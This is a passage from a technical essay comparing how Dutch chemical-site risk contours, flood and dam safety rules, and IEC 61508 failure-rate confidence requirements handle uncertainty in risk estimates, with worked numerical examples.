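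An imaginary site with ten pressurised tanks of toxic gas shows how the calculation works. The method uses three accidents for each storage tank: the contents escape all at once, they escape over ten minutes, or they leak through a 10-millimetre hole. The prescribed frequency of the first accident is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for each pressure vessel, so the total for ten tanks is 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. In this example, the assumed totals for the other two are 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year for the ten-minute release and 10⁻⁴ a year for the leak.

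The program then models the spread of the gas, as HSE's RISKAT did, and the chance of death at each point. For each accident, it multiplies the frequency by the chance that the cloud reaches the point and by the chance of death if it does. With invented values for those two chances, the risk at 300 and 600 metres is:

| Release | Frequency a year | Chance that the cloud reaches the point | Chance of death at 300 m / 600 m | Risk at 300 m | Risk at 600 m |
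|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Over ten minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Small hole | 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 0.02 / 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the risk falls by the same proportion with each metre, it reaches 10⁻⁶ at about 480 metres, so a developer may build houses at 500 metres but not at 450.

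The calculated risk does not correspond to any particular statistic, such as a mean or a median. If all three frequencies were medians with an error factor of 10, their means would be 2.7 times as high. The mean risk at 600 metres would then be 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, and houses there would be illegal.

Uijt de Haag and colleagues at RIVM say that the method is meant to be conservative where uncertainty is large, but that past choices have not always been conservative. When analysts derive new failure frequencies, they report 50% and 95% upper confidence bounds and use the 95% bound where possible. For a component with no recorded failures, the 95% bound is 4.3 times the 50% bound. A calculation can therefore combine old frequencies of unknown confidence with new ones at 95%, so the confidence level of the contour as a whole is unknown.

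### What the fixed figures leave out

The method's harshest critics were members of the Hazardous Substances Council, which advised the Dutch government. Van Xanten and colleagues tested the method on filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). The worst accident there is a road tanker bursting, after which the liquid boils almost instantly and can burn as a fireball.

For a station selling 1,000 cubic metres a year, supplied by tankers without heat-resistant cladding, the prescribed calculation put the 10⁻⁶ contour 50 metres from the filling point. Using a 50% higher probability of a tanker explosion during unloading doubled the distance to 100 metres. Using a tenfold higher probability increased it to 190 metres and made the area inside the contour 14 times as large as the original.

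The contour is this sensitive partly because the method uses so few accidents. Uijt de Haag and colleagues explain that the calculated risk may then hardly change over hundreds of metres, so a small change in frequency moves the contour a long way. At the ten-tank site, the risk falls by less than half between 300 and 600 metres, and raising the frequencies by 50% would move the contour from 480 metres to beyond 600.

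A tenfold error in the frequency is also plausible. Van Xanten and colleagues traced the Dutch figure for pressure vessels to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels. A Dutch pilot study of six industrial sites near Rotterdam, published in 1982, reduced the failure rate from those studies by a factor of at least ten without a thorough argument, and the manual used the lower rate. For this kind of explosion at a fixed installation, HSE used 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 40 to 140 times the Dutch value.

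The manual also leaves out human error and collisions, assuming that every site has the standard safeguards. The earlier guidelines required analysts to add 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year for such causes when they could not be excluded, which would raise the frequency about tenfold. One incorrect assumption about ignition remained in the manual to keep results consistent with previous assessments.

Other choices make the Dutch calculation more pessimistic. For a fireball from a large tanker, the prescribed formula predicts that more than half of the people within 200 metres would die. A British formula puts that distance at 130 metres, and a third formula puts it at 70 metres. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, but nobody designed the calculation to make them do so, and the net error will differ between a fireball and a toxic cloud.

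Fixed frequencies also prevent most safety measures from affecting the calculated risk. A company that inspects its tanks twice as often gets the same contour as one that does the minimum. Users told RIVM's evaluators that this was an important drawback, especially when a company proposed safety measures to solve a planning conflict. The law allows a different model if it is demonstrably better for the site, well documented, relevant to the decision and available to competitors. In the first five years there were two requests. RIVM rejected one immediately for lack of information and found the other, a model of burning gas jets, acceptable provided that others could use it too.

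Van Xanten and colleagues call the stability of the results "artificially high" because it comes from a policy decision to fix the inputs. The disagreement that ASSURANCE exposed remains, but readers can no longer see it in a single prescribed calculation. Uijt de Haag and colleagues concede that this uniformity may lead users to treat the results as accurate, particularly when a few metres decide whether a plan is lawful.

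### Equal treatment and shared error

Fairness is a strong argument for prescribing the calculation. Two companies with identical plants get identical contours, and neither can gain by hiring a consultant whose program produces smaller ones. Inspectors have the same software and receive the input files, so they can rerun the calculation. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that users value this highly, and that authorities and analysts argue less. Their institute manages the method, which is a reason for some caution, but they are frank about its faults.

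One problem with the compulsory program was that it looked easy enough for anyone to use. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to attend a four-day course. Together they did only about 250 assessments a year, so most had little practice, and the quality of the assessments varied widely. Even when the inputs are prescribed, an analyst can copy them wrongly or model a complex plant with default values.

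The larger objection is that an error in the prescribed method affects every assessment. When consultants choose their own models, some contours are too small and others too large, but if the prescribed frequencies are all ten times too low, every contour is too small. People living just outside a contour then face a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the limit. Comparing assessments cannot reveal such an error, because all of them contain it.

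New versions of the program have revealed shared errors, though those found so far have usually had modest effects. When RIVM was preparing to replace version 6.54, it recalculated 149 situations (*Consequence study SAFETI-NL 8*). The restricted zone shrank in about two-thirds of them and grew in the rest. In two cases, the larger zone contributed to a problem that companies or local authorities would have had to remedy.

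While investigating why a contour around a warehouse had changed, Geertzema and colleagues found a programming error in version 8.3, which was compulsory until the end of 2024. Large experiments had also shown that this version underestimated ground-level concentrations of carbon dioxide after a pipeline rupture. The new model gives larger contours for such pipelines, but across all sites the differences between the two versions are small.

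With a central method, one revision corrects the calculations for every site. But each revision requires a change in the law and a study of its effects on land use, and it can make existing plans unlawful. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warned that the financial consequences could keep new knowledge out of the method. In response, RIVM and other parties set out a procedure for updates in RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*.

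Some evidence suggests that the Dutch contours do not differ greatly from what other countries' methods would produce. Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011), in *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, applied the very different British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods to an imaginary LPG plant and obtained similar safety distances. This agreement cannot show that the distances are right, since no country has had enough accidents to check them against.

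### Flood defences and the mean

The Netherlands treats uncertainty differently in flood protection. Since 2017, Dutch law has limited the yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of the main flood defences. In a full probabilistic assessment, engineers include their uncertainty about soil strength and extreme water-level statistics in that probability, so the number they compare with the standard is in effect a mean.

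Take a dike with a standard of 1 in 3,000 a year. Engineers see a 10% chance that a weak layer runs beneath it. With the layer, the yearly probability of failure is 1 in 100, and without it 1 in 100,000. The mean is

0.1 × 10⁻² + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.0 × 10⁻³,

or about 1 in 1,000, so the dike fails the test even though it is probably sound. If boreholes show that there is no weak layer, the probability falls to 1 in 100,000 and the dike passes without any construction work. If the rules instead prescribed a standard failure probability for every dike of that type, the boreholes would make no difference to the verdict.

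The two rules probably differ because different people use the results. Public water authorities both assess and strengthen the dikes, so they benefit from knowing where research could reduce construction costs. The risk contour around a chemical plant affects both the company and its neighbours, and each side has a reason to dispute any probability based on judgement. If the calculated risk at a building plot depended on one engineer's estimate of a 10% chance of a hidden defect, the landowner could find another engineer who estimated 1%.

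The Dutch government could prescribe the inputs for chemical sites without ignoring epistemic uncertainty. Van Xanten and colleagues suggested a Bayesian method that would include it in the calculated risk, partly to avoid "fruitless discussions" about the true figure. RIVM could derive a mean for each failure frequency once, taking the uncertainty into account, and prescribe those means to everyone. Analysts would still obtain identical contours, and it would be clear which statistic of the uncertain frequencies the limit applied to. Companies would still get no credit for better maintenance, and uncertainty about how gas spreads or how much of it is fatal would have to be included in the same way.

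## Mean estimates and stated confidence in dam safety since 1994

American dam safety agencies compare a mean or best estimate of risk with a numeric limit, then have their engineers state separately how confident they are in the result, usually in words such as "high" or "low". Their confidence helps determine whether the owner should repair the dam or first investigate it further.

Dam engineers used to work to pass-or-fail standards. According to *Tri Agency Risk Review Final Report* (2020), a dam whose failure might kill one person typically had to meet the same requirements as one whose failure might kill thousands. In 1994 the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) published guidelines on risk assessment that adapted the British idea of tolerable risk, and it revised them in 2003 and 2022. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns 360 of the larger dams and dikes in the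 western states, issued interim guidelines in 1997 and replaced them with *Guidelines for Achieving Public Protection in Dam Safety Decisionmaking* (2003). The US Army Corps of Engineers adapted later editions of the Australian and Reclamation guidelines in *Safety of Dams* (2014). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydropower dams, issued its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* in 2016.

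### Building the estimate

A team of engineers begins by listing "potential failure modes", written accounts of how a dam could go from normal operation to an uncontrolled release of water. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) gives an example for an earth dam on fractured granite. As the reservoir rises, seeping water scours soil from the base of the dam and carries it away through cracks in the rock. The soil above is firm enough to hold up the roof of the growing cavity, and nothing washes in to plug it. Water breaks out downstream, attempts to stop it fail, and the crest collapses.

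The team divides this account into events and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the events before it. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The reservoir reaches the critical level in a given year | 0.1 |
| Erosion begins | 0.01 |
| No filter layer stops the moving soil | 0.5 |
| The cavity stays open and grows | 0.8 |
| Attempts to stop the leak fail and the dam breaches | 0.2 |
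| All five | 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year |

The engineers do the same for the other failure modes and usually add up the results. They also estimate how many people each failure would kill and multiply that number by the failure's yearly probability. If this failure would kill five people, the expected loss is 4 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates deaths mainly from the severity of the flood and the warning time, using fatality rates from about 60 historical cases, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city.

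Only the first probability in the table would come from published statistical procedures. The engineers judge the others in a meeting. They start at 0.5 or at a reference frequency, list the evidence that makes the event more or less likely, and adjust the figure.

Epistemic uncertainty dominates the result because most of these judgements concern the condition of one dam, which is fixed but which the engineers can't see. For example, a continuous path along which soil can wash away either exists or doesn't. If the probability that erosion begins is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the dam's failure probability rises to 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

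The mean also depends on how the person running the meeting handles disagreement. Suppose four engineers put the probability of erosion at 0.01 and a fifth puts it at 0.2. Their average is 0.048, which would give a failure probability of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. But the Bureau of Reclamation wants the mean of the distribution to match the majority of the estimates and generally gives outliers less weight, which would keep the failure probability near 8 × 10⁻⁵. This approach limits the effect of wild guesses, but it could discount a correct warning from the one engineer who has seen this kind of failure before.

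### The limits

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Interim Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) state that the probability of a life-threatening failure should be below 1 in 10,000 a year and the expected loss of life should be below 0.001 deaths a year. The second target is stricter for failures that would kill more than ten people. For example, a failure that would kill 100 should have a probability below 1 in 100,000 a year.

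Both thresholds remain in force, and the Bureau of Reclamation reports that the other federal agencies use the same basic ones. The Bureau defends the first by noting that the average American's yearly risk of death from all causes, about 0.009, is 90 times higher. Living below a dam close to the limit would therefore add little to a typical person's risk.

When a dam's risk is above the limits, FERC calls it unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, while Reclamation says only that there is more justification for reducing or better understanding it.

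Reclamation's limit on the probability of failure stops falling at 10⁻⁶ a year, however many people a failure would kill. For a failure that would kill 10,000, this permits 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the general figure. Reclamation explains that further spending on such improbable failures brings diminishing returns and would compete with spending on dams much more likely to fail. In 2011 it also acknowledged that engineers have a limited ability to demonstrate probabilities below one in a million. FERC instead requires a thorough review of any dam whose failure is estimated to be this improbable but would kill this many people, and looks critically at the confidence in that estimate.

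### Confidence as a separate statement

The American agencies' instructions keep uncertainty out of the comparison with the limit, or at least keep that comparison from settling the matter:

| Agency | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation, 2011 | Uncertainty is "not used explicitly in evaluating risks relative to the risk assessment guidelines" |
| US Army Corps of Engineers, 2014 | The limits "should not be used alone to prescribe decisions" |
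| FERC, 2016 | The same wording as Reclamation's in 2011 |
| Bureau of Reclamation, 2022 | Engineers must "understand the key sources of uncertainty" and their effect on confidence |

In 2011, Reclamation compared the mean estimate with its limits. It now plots a "best estimate" and doesn't specify whether that is a mean or a median, although some passages still refer to the mean.

The choice between means and medians can decide whether a dam is above the limit. Suppose a dam has two failure modes, each with a median of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year and an error factor of 10. Adding the medians gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the limit, while adding the means gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above it. The sum of the means is the mean of the total, but the sum of the medians is not its median.

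The Bureau of Reclamation defines uncertainty as the interval over which a best estimate could range because of limited knowledge or inherent randomness. Confidence depends on whether new information could meaningfully change the total estimate. If a dam's failure probability is somewhere between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ a year, the estimate is very uncertain, but confidence can be high because the whole range is far below the limit of 10⁻⁴. A range from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ is much narrower, but confidence is lower because a modest study could move the best estimate across the limit.

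This kind of confidence resembles the Norwegian grades for strength of knowledge, but it has a more definite effect on what engineers do next. When confidence is low, Reclamation's engineers first try to raise it, for example by drilling boreholes or updating the flood estimates. When confidence and risk are both high, they concentrate on reducing the risk. The US Army Corps of Engineers also uses confidence categories in its periodic assessments, separate from those for the likelihood and consequences of failure.

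Reclamation draws an uncertainty band around its best estimate, but the band doesn't correspond to a stated percentile. Previously, a spreadsheet calculated the band by adding up the lower bounds for all failure modes and, separately, the upper bounds. Reclamation is dropping this method, partly because adding the same percentile for each failure mode doesn't always give that percentile of the total. It also found that users treated the band as objective and hesitated to change it even when it didn't match what they knew. The team now chooses a range that it considers reasonable.

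### A dam just below the limit

Suppose that the earth dam's estimate has the same lognormal distribution as the running example. Its mean of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year is below 10⁻⁴, although about 20% of the distribution lies above that value. With five expected deaths, the dam also meets the limit on loss of life, but it would exceed that limit if a failure would kill 13 people.

Reclamation would give little weight to a pass by such a small margin, because it regards estimates slightly above and slightly below the limit as often indistinguishable. Its next step would depend on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the main doubt is whether the builders installed a continuous filter layer, which would stop soil from washing out. The engineers see a 20% chance that the layer is missing. Without it the failure probability is 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and with it 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the mean is

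0.2 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.8 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 8 × 10⁻⁵.

As with the Dutch dike, boreholes could move the estimate well above or well below the limit, so confidence is low and the case for drilling is strong.

Suppose instead that the same spread comes from a disagreement about soil behaviour that no affordable study could resolve. The best estimate is then unlikely to change soon, so confidence is high on a literal reading of Reclamation's definition, even though the engineers know no more about the true risk than they did in the first case. The definition works well for deciding whether to pay for a study, but not for describing how much the engineers know.

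When the range of an estimate straddles a limit, FERC's rule is to assess whether the part above the limit is "significant enough to warrant further action or studies". FERC doesn't say whether 20% is significant. Even if FERC accepts the estimate, the owner must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). FERC doesn't accept an owner's inability to pay as a reason not to reduce the risk, though it may allow more time.

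The US Army Corps of Engineers also applies the ALARP principle below the limit. In Australia, ANCOLD lets regulators decide whether a risk is tolerable. The New South Wales government's *Risk reports for declared dams* advises owners to agree on the assumptions and level of precision with their specialist "so that the uncertainty of the result is understood". For dams with the most serious potential consequences, a second independent specialist must review the calculations. Victoria updated its *Strategic Framework for Dam Safety Regulation* (2024) to take account of ANCOLD's 2022 edition.

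None of these agencies would automatically order the owner to empty the reservoir. The dam would exceed a limit on the 90th percentile, but the owner might only drill the same boreholes.

The two-part approach is harder to defend when an estimate is well above the limit. The Bureau of Reclamation assigns each dam a priority from 1 (immediate) to 5 (low). A relatively high risk with moderate to high confidence is typically priority 3, and the agency may need to consider interim protection. A relatively high risk with low confidence is typically priority 4, and routine monitoring may be enough. Greater uncertainty can therefore delay protection for people downstream, whereas HSE tends to respond to uncertainty with more caution. Because money spent on rebuilding a sound dam is not available for a dangerous one, Reclamation's approach makes sense if the investigation is quick, but less so if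 it takes years.

Reclamation is more cautious once it decides to modify a dam. As a rule of thumb, it used to aim for a mean risk no more than a tenth of the limit, partly because later studies might raise the estimate. With an error factor of 10, a mean of 10⁻⁵ leaves about a 1% chance that the true value is above 10⁻⁴, compared with 20% for the dam in the example. The margin gives about 99% confidence without a specified percentile, but only if the error factor is right.

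### Levees and the 1% flood

The Corps did specify percentages when it evaluated levees for the National Flood Insurance Program. A levee had to contain the flood that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Because the height of that flood is uncertain, the Corps required a minimum probability, called assurance, that the levee was higher than the flood would reach. The minimum was 90% if the levee had at least three feet of freeboard (height above the estimated flood level) and 95% if it had less.

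If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the rule gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the flood level | Freeboard | Assurance | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 feet | 2.5 feet | 95% | 95% | Passes |
| 2 feet | 2.5 feet | 89% | 95% | Fails |
| 2 feet | 3 feet | 93% | 90% | Passes |
| 3 feet | 3 feet | 84% | 90% | Fails |

The last levee would need about 3.9 feet of freeboard. A fixed rule would have required three feet for both this levee and the one above it in the table, although engineers know less about the last levee's river. Under the percentage rule, the owner can either raise the levee or collect better data on the flood.

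An explicit percentage was workable here because the 1% flood is fairly close to recorded experience. A river with 60 years of measurements has a 45% chance of having had at least one flood that large, and smaller floods also help show how flood levels vary. Hydrologists have standard methods for turning such a record into an estimate with a margin of error. A dam with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ a year, however, has only a 0.6% chance of failing in 60 years, and its operating record gives little evidence of whether a filter layer is missing.

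The percentage also covered only whether water would rise above the levee. Engineers checked separately whether the soil would hold. A levee with 90% assurance could still fail from seepage before the water reached the top.

The Bureau of Reclamation makes a similar distinction when it plans construction work on a dam. It suggests that protecting against the 99th percentile of the 100-year flood may sometimes be better than protecting against the mean 1,000-year flood. The agency can calculate such a percentile from flood records, and it can choose a cautious value because it controls when and how the work takes place.

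The Corps has since extended its approach for dams to levees. Its 2022 bulletin, *ECB 2022-7*, applies tolerable risk guidelines to the design of dams and levees, including repairs and improvements. Levee designers must therefore also consider failure modes whose probabilities depend on judgement.

### Oroville and the limits of judgement

Critics object that a mean calculated from experts' judgements looks like a measurement but isn't one. The spillway failure at Oroville Dam in California in February 2017 strengthened this objection. The dam did not breach, but authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people, and reconstruction cost over a billion dollars.

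An independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that years of inspections and reviews had not revealed how weak the spillway was, and it criticised the industry's usual method of identifying failure modes. The Bureau of Reclamation cites the report for the argument that the bureau's own way of estimating probabilities relies too heavily on "inherently fallible" engineering judgement.

Reclamation replies that the probabilities don't have to be precise to be useful. Its engineers estimate the chance of simple physical events, such as whether a crack will open, rather than abstract statistical parameters. The estimates help decide which dams get money first, and they are only one part of a written "dam safety case" that also covers the dam's design, construction and performance. An error of a factor of two or three should therefore rarely change a decision.

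That is a fair answer to the charge of false precision. Raising the example dam's estimate from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ would put it over the limit, but under the Bureau of Reclamation's rules the engineers would still be weighing a borderline case with the same evidence. The answer fits less well with the agency's defence of the limit. In 2011 Reclamation called its risk estimates "little more than index values", useful for ranking dams. It now justifies the limit of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with the rate at which Americans die, but an index value can't be compared with a death rate.

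The reply also doesn't address the problem at Oroville, where reviewers had not recognised a danger. A failure mode that isn't on the list contributes nothing to the mean or to any percentile. Even a perfect estimate of breach probability would have excluded the event, because the dam held.

In response, Reclamation's engineers have since 2022 also considered "incomplete failure modes", which cause serious damage or disruption without a breach. They place each one on a grid of likelihood and economic cost, but no numeric limit applies. Different teams may identify different threats at the same dam, which Reclamation welcomes because successive reviews will then cover more possibilities.

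Reviewers can also check a risk assessment against traditional design standards. Fell and Rodd, who peer-review assessments of large concrete dams in Australia, report that the standards and the risk criteria sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same dam. One reason is that risk analysts may assume neighbouring sections of the dam will share the load. Reviewers can then examine that assumption, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

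The Bureau of Reclamation doesn't let designers cite a low risk estimate as grounds for leaving out a standard safety feature to save money. Its example is its own Teton Dam, which failed in 1976. Designers had replaced some of the planned grouting with trenches that put erodible soil against open cracks in the rock. The trenches looked like a familiar design, so nobody immediately saw the danger.

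## Confidence levels for failure data in industry and rail since 1998

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, specifies confidence levels for its numeric targets, unlike most of the rules described so far. Its 2010 edition requires at least 70% confidence in component failure rates. For one of its two design routes, it also requires more than 90% confidence that the whole system meets its target. European rail rules set similar targets without a confidence level.

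The standard covers systems that detect a dangerous condition and act on it, such as a pressure sensor, controller and valve that together shut off the flow into a vessel. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces the standard's origins to the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace simple relays. Many engineers doubted that they could use the new controllers for safety, because a software fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998. According to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011), the standard's approach of quantifying a risk and reducing it until it is acceptable was new at the time. The usual practice had been to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it.

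### Safety integrity levels

A company first works out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 20 years without protection, and the company tolerates one burst in 25,000 years. The shutoff function may then fail on no more than 1 in 1,250 of the occasions when the vessel needs it, a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁴. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

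| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel needs a SIL 3 function. The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and the hourly failure rate applies to those that act more often or continuously.

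If a single component has hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ and technicians test it every τ hours, its average probability of failure on demand is λτ/2. The factor of one half arises for the same reason as it did for the aircraft's backup pump. As in aviation's average probability per flight hour, λ is treated as known.

### The 70% and 90% rules

The 70% rule, in clause 7.4.9.5 of the standard's second part, applies to the failure rates used in the calculation. Kenexis, a consultancy, explains that the limit is single-sided, so an analyst who uses it is 70% confident that the true rate is below the figure used.

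The 90% rule, in clause 7.4.4.3.3, applies to the result, but only for companies that choose "Route 2H" to decide how much redundancy a design needs. The standard sets a minimum number of failures that each part of a system must tolerate, whatever the calculated probability. Lundteigen compares these minimums to brake pads because they prevent an analyst with optimistic failure rates from justifying too simple a design.

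Under the older Route 1H, the minimum depends on the "safe failure fraction", the share of a component's failures that are harmless to safety or that automatic diagnostics detect. Manufacturers learned to inflate this share. SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, says that analysts frequently counted failures with no effect on the component's main functions as safe ones. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes such failures from the fraction. It also introduced Route 2H, which drops the fraction if there are enough field data on the component's failures.

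Route 2H can require less hardware than Route 1H. For a simple valve with a safe failure fraction below 60%, a SIL 3 function needs three valves in series on Route 1H but only two on Route 2H, according to PTQ (2024), a refining-industry magazine. To use Route 2H, the company has to include the uncertainty of all its failure data in the calculation and improve the system until the company is more than 90% confident of meeting the target. Lundteigen notes that including this uncertainty usually raises the calculated probability of failure, so the designer may have to put some of the redundancy back.

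Plant owners and system integrators in the process industry mostly follow IEC 61511, a companion standard. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), clause 11.9.4 of IEC 61511 requires analysts to account for uncertainty in the data. They can do so by using a 70% upper bound for each failure rate as a conservative single value.

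IEC committees have been drafting a third edition of IEC 61508, but Lundteigen's course text, revised in July 2026, still uses the 2010 edition.

### Calculating an upper confidence bound

If a type of component fails at a constant rate λ, the number of failures in T hours of operation follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. If users have recorded n failures in that time, the upper bound on λ at confidence C is the rate at which the probability of n or fewer failures is 1 − C.

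With no failures, that probability is exp(−λT), so the bound is

λ = −ln(1 − C) / T.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, which gives engineers a simple rule: three divided by the failure-free hours. For any number of failures, the bound is

λ = χ²(C; 2n + 2) / 2T,

where χ²(C; 2n + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. Published tables list it. For a million hours of operation, the formula gives these failure rates per hour:

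| Failures | Failures divided by hours | 50% bound | 70% bound | 90% bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The choice of confidence level matters most when there are few failures. With no failures, the 95% bound is 2.5 times the 70% bound, but with 20 failures it is only 1.25 times the 70% bound. The bound also gives a usable figure for a component that has never failed, where dividing failures by hours gives zero.

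The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), a guide from a British industry group, works through the case of four motors that suffered two failures in five years. The average rate is 0.1 a year and the 70% bound is 0.18 a year. (The guide's text gives the degrees of freedom as 2n + 1, but its example uses the correct 2n + 2.)

A 90% confidence requirement can be ambiguous. According to the guide, a manufacturer claiming that a product is "proven in use" needs data with a 90% confidence interval, so the chance that the true performance is worse may be at most 5%. A 90% interval leaves 5% above it and 5% below, so its upper end is the 95% single-sided bound. For two failures in a million hours, an engineer who reads "90%" as an interval has to use a failure rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, while one who reads it as a single-sided bound can use 5.3 × 10⁻⁶.

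The formula also shows how weak some customary evidence is. Engineers often cite a suggestion in Part 7 of IEC 61508 that field experience should cover ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of service. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out that showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence takes about three million hours. If a component runs for 100,000 hours without a failure, its 70% bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With a test once a year, the average probability of failure on demand is then 0.053, which meets only SIL 1. With the 95% bound, it is 0.13, which is too high even for SIL 1.

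### Averages from complete records

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association argues that companies can use average failure rates instead of the 70% bound if the underlying field data include every relevant cause of failure, though it wants analysts to report a confidence interval alongside the average. SINTEF's handbook, the usual source of failure rates for the Norwegian petroleum industry, also recommends averages.

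The handbook's entry for smoke detectors helps to test this position. It includes three records for which SINTEF gives both failures and operating hours. The bounds below follow from the formula, in failures per million hours:

| Record | Dangerous failures | Million detector-hours | Average | 70% bound | 90% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore database, 1990s | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
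| Onshore plant | 2 | 7.1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Semi-submersible platform | 8 | 13.8 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The records count slightly different failures, since only the first includes dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics would detect. Even so, the bounds are much closer together than the averages. Moving from 70% to 90% confidence raises the platform's rate by a quarter. SINTEF recommends a rate of 0.7 per million hours for undetected dangerous failures, while another handbook it cites gives 1.65. Switching handbooks therefore changes the result more than moving from 70% to 90% confidence.

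Which failures a record includes can matter even more. SINTEF attributes 60% of critical smoke-detector failures to maintenance errors and 40% to ordinary wear. A manufacturer that counted only wear would report a rate of 0.28 per million hours instead of 0.7, and if its record were large, the 95% bound would be barely higher. An average that includes all failures is therefore safer than a 95% bound calculated from such an incomplete record. SINTEF finds that manufacturers' rates for dangerous undetected failures are often ten or more times lower than those in general handbooks.

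The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's argument is therefore sound for common equipment with long records, but not for new devices, whose observed average failure rate is likely to be zero or to depend on one or two events. The 70% rule is most useful for these devices. The association also represents companies that would pay for any extra hardware.

A long record doesn't remove all the uncertainty either. The 61508 Association says that conditions at a particular site can make the failure rate up to three times higher or lower than the norm for similar components. The chi-squared formula leaves out this variation because it assumes that every component in the record, and the one in the new system, fails at the same rate. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) assesses data uncertainty in more detail than an earlier edition and draws on much more operating experience.

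### Confidence in the system result

Using a 70% or 90% bound for every component doesn't give the same level of confidence in the system. Suppose a SIL 2 function consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve, and fails if any of them fails. Each has had two dangerous failures in five million hours, and technicians test the whole function once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The average probability of failure on demand is the sum of the three failure rates multiplied by half the test interval, 4,380 hours, and it has to be below 10⁻².

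To find the confidence in the result, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation, which FAA's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Reliability Analysis* (2005) also describes for spacecraft. It has four steps:

1. Give each failure rate a probability distribution that reflects its record.
2. Draw one value at random for each rate and calculate the system's probability of failure.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
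4. Sort the results and find the share that meets the target.

With a flat prior, meaning that the analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the percentiles of each component's distribution are the same as its chi-squared bounds. The sum of the three rates then has a known distribution, so it's possible to calculate what the simulation would converge on:

| Method | Probability of failure on demand | Meets 10⁻²? |
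|---|---|---|
| Average rate for each component | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | Yes |
| 70% bound for each component | 9.5 × 10⁻³ | Yes |
| 90th percentile of the system result | 1.14 × 10⁻² | No |
| 90% bound for each component | 1.40 × 10⁻² | No |

The second row is at about the 75th percentile of the system result and the last row is at about the 98th, which illustrates the compounding that troubled the British nuclear industry. The probability that the function meets its target is about 80%, so it would pass under the 70% rule but fail under the 90% rule.

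The company could add a second valve or sensor, or test more often. Testing every ten months would lower the 90th percentile to 9.5 × 10⁻³, and the function would pass. If two of the components were the same model, the analyst would have to draw a single failure rate for both in each round, as with the aircraft's identical pumps.

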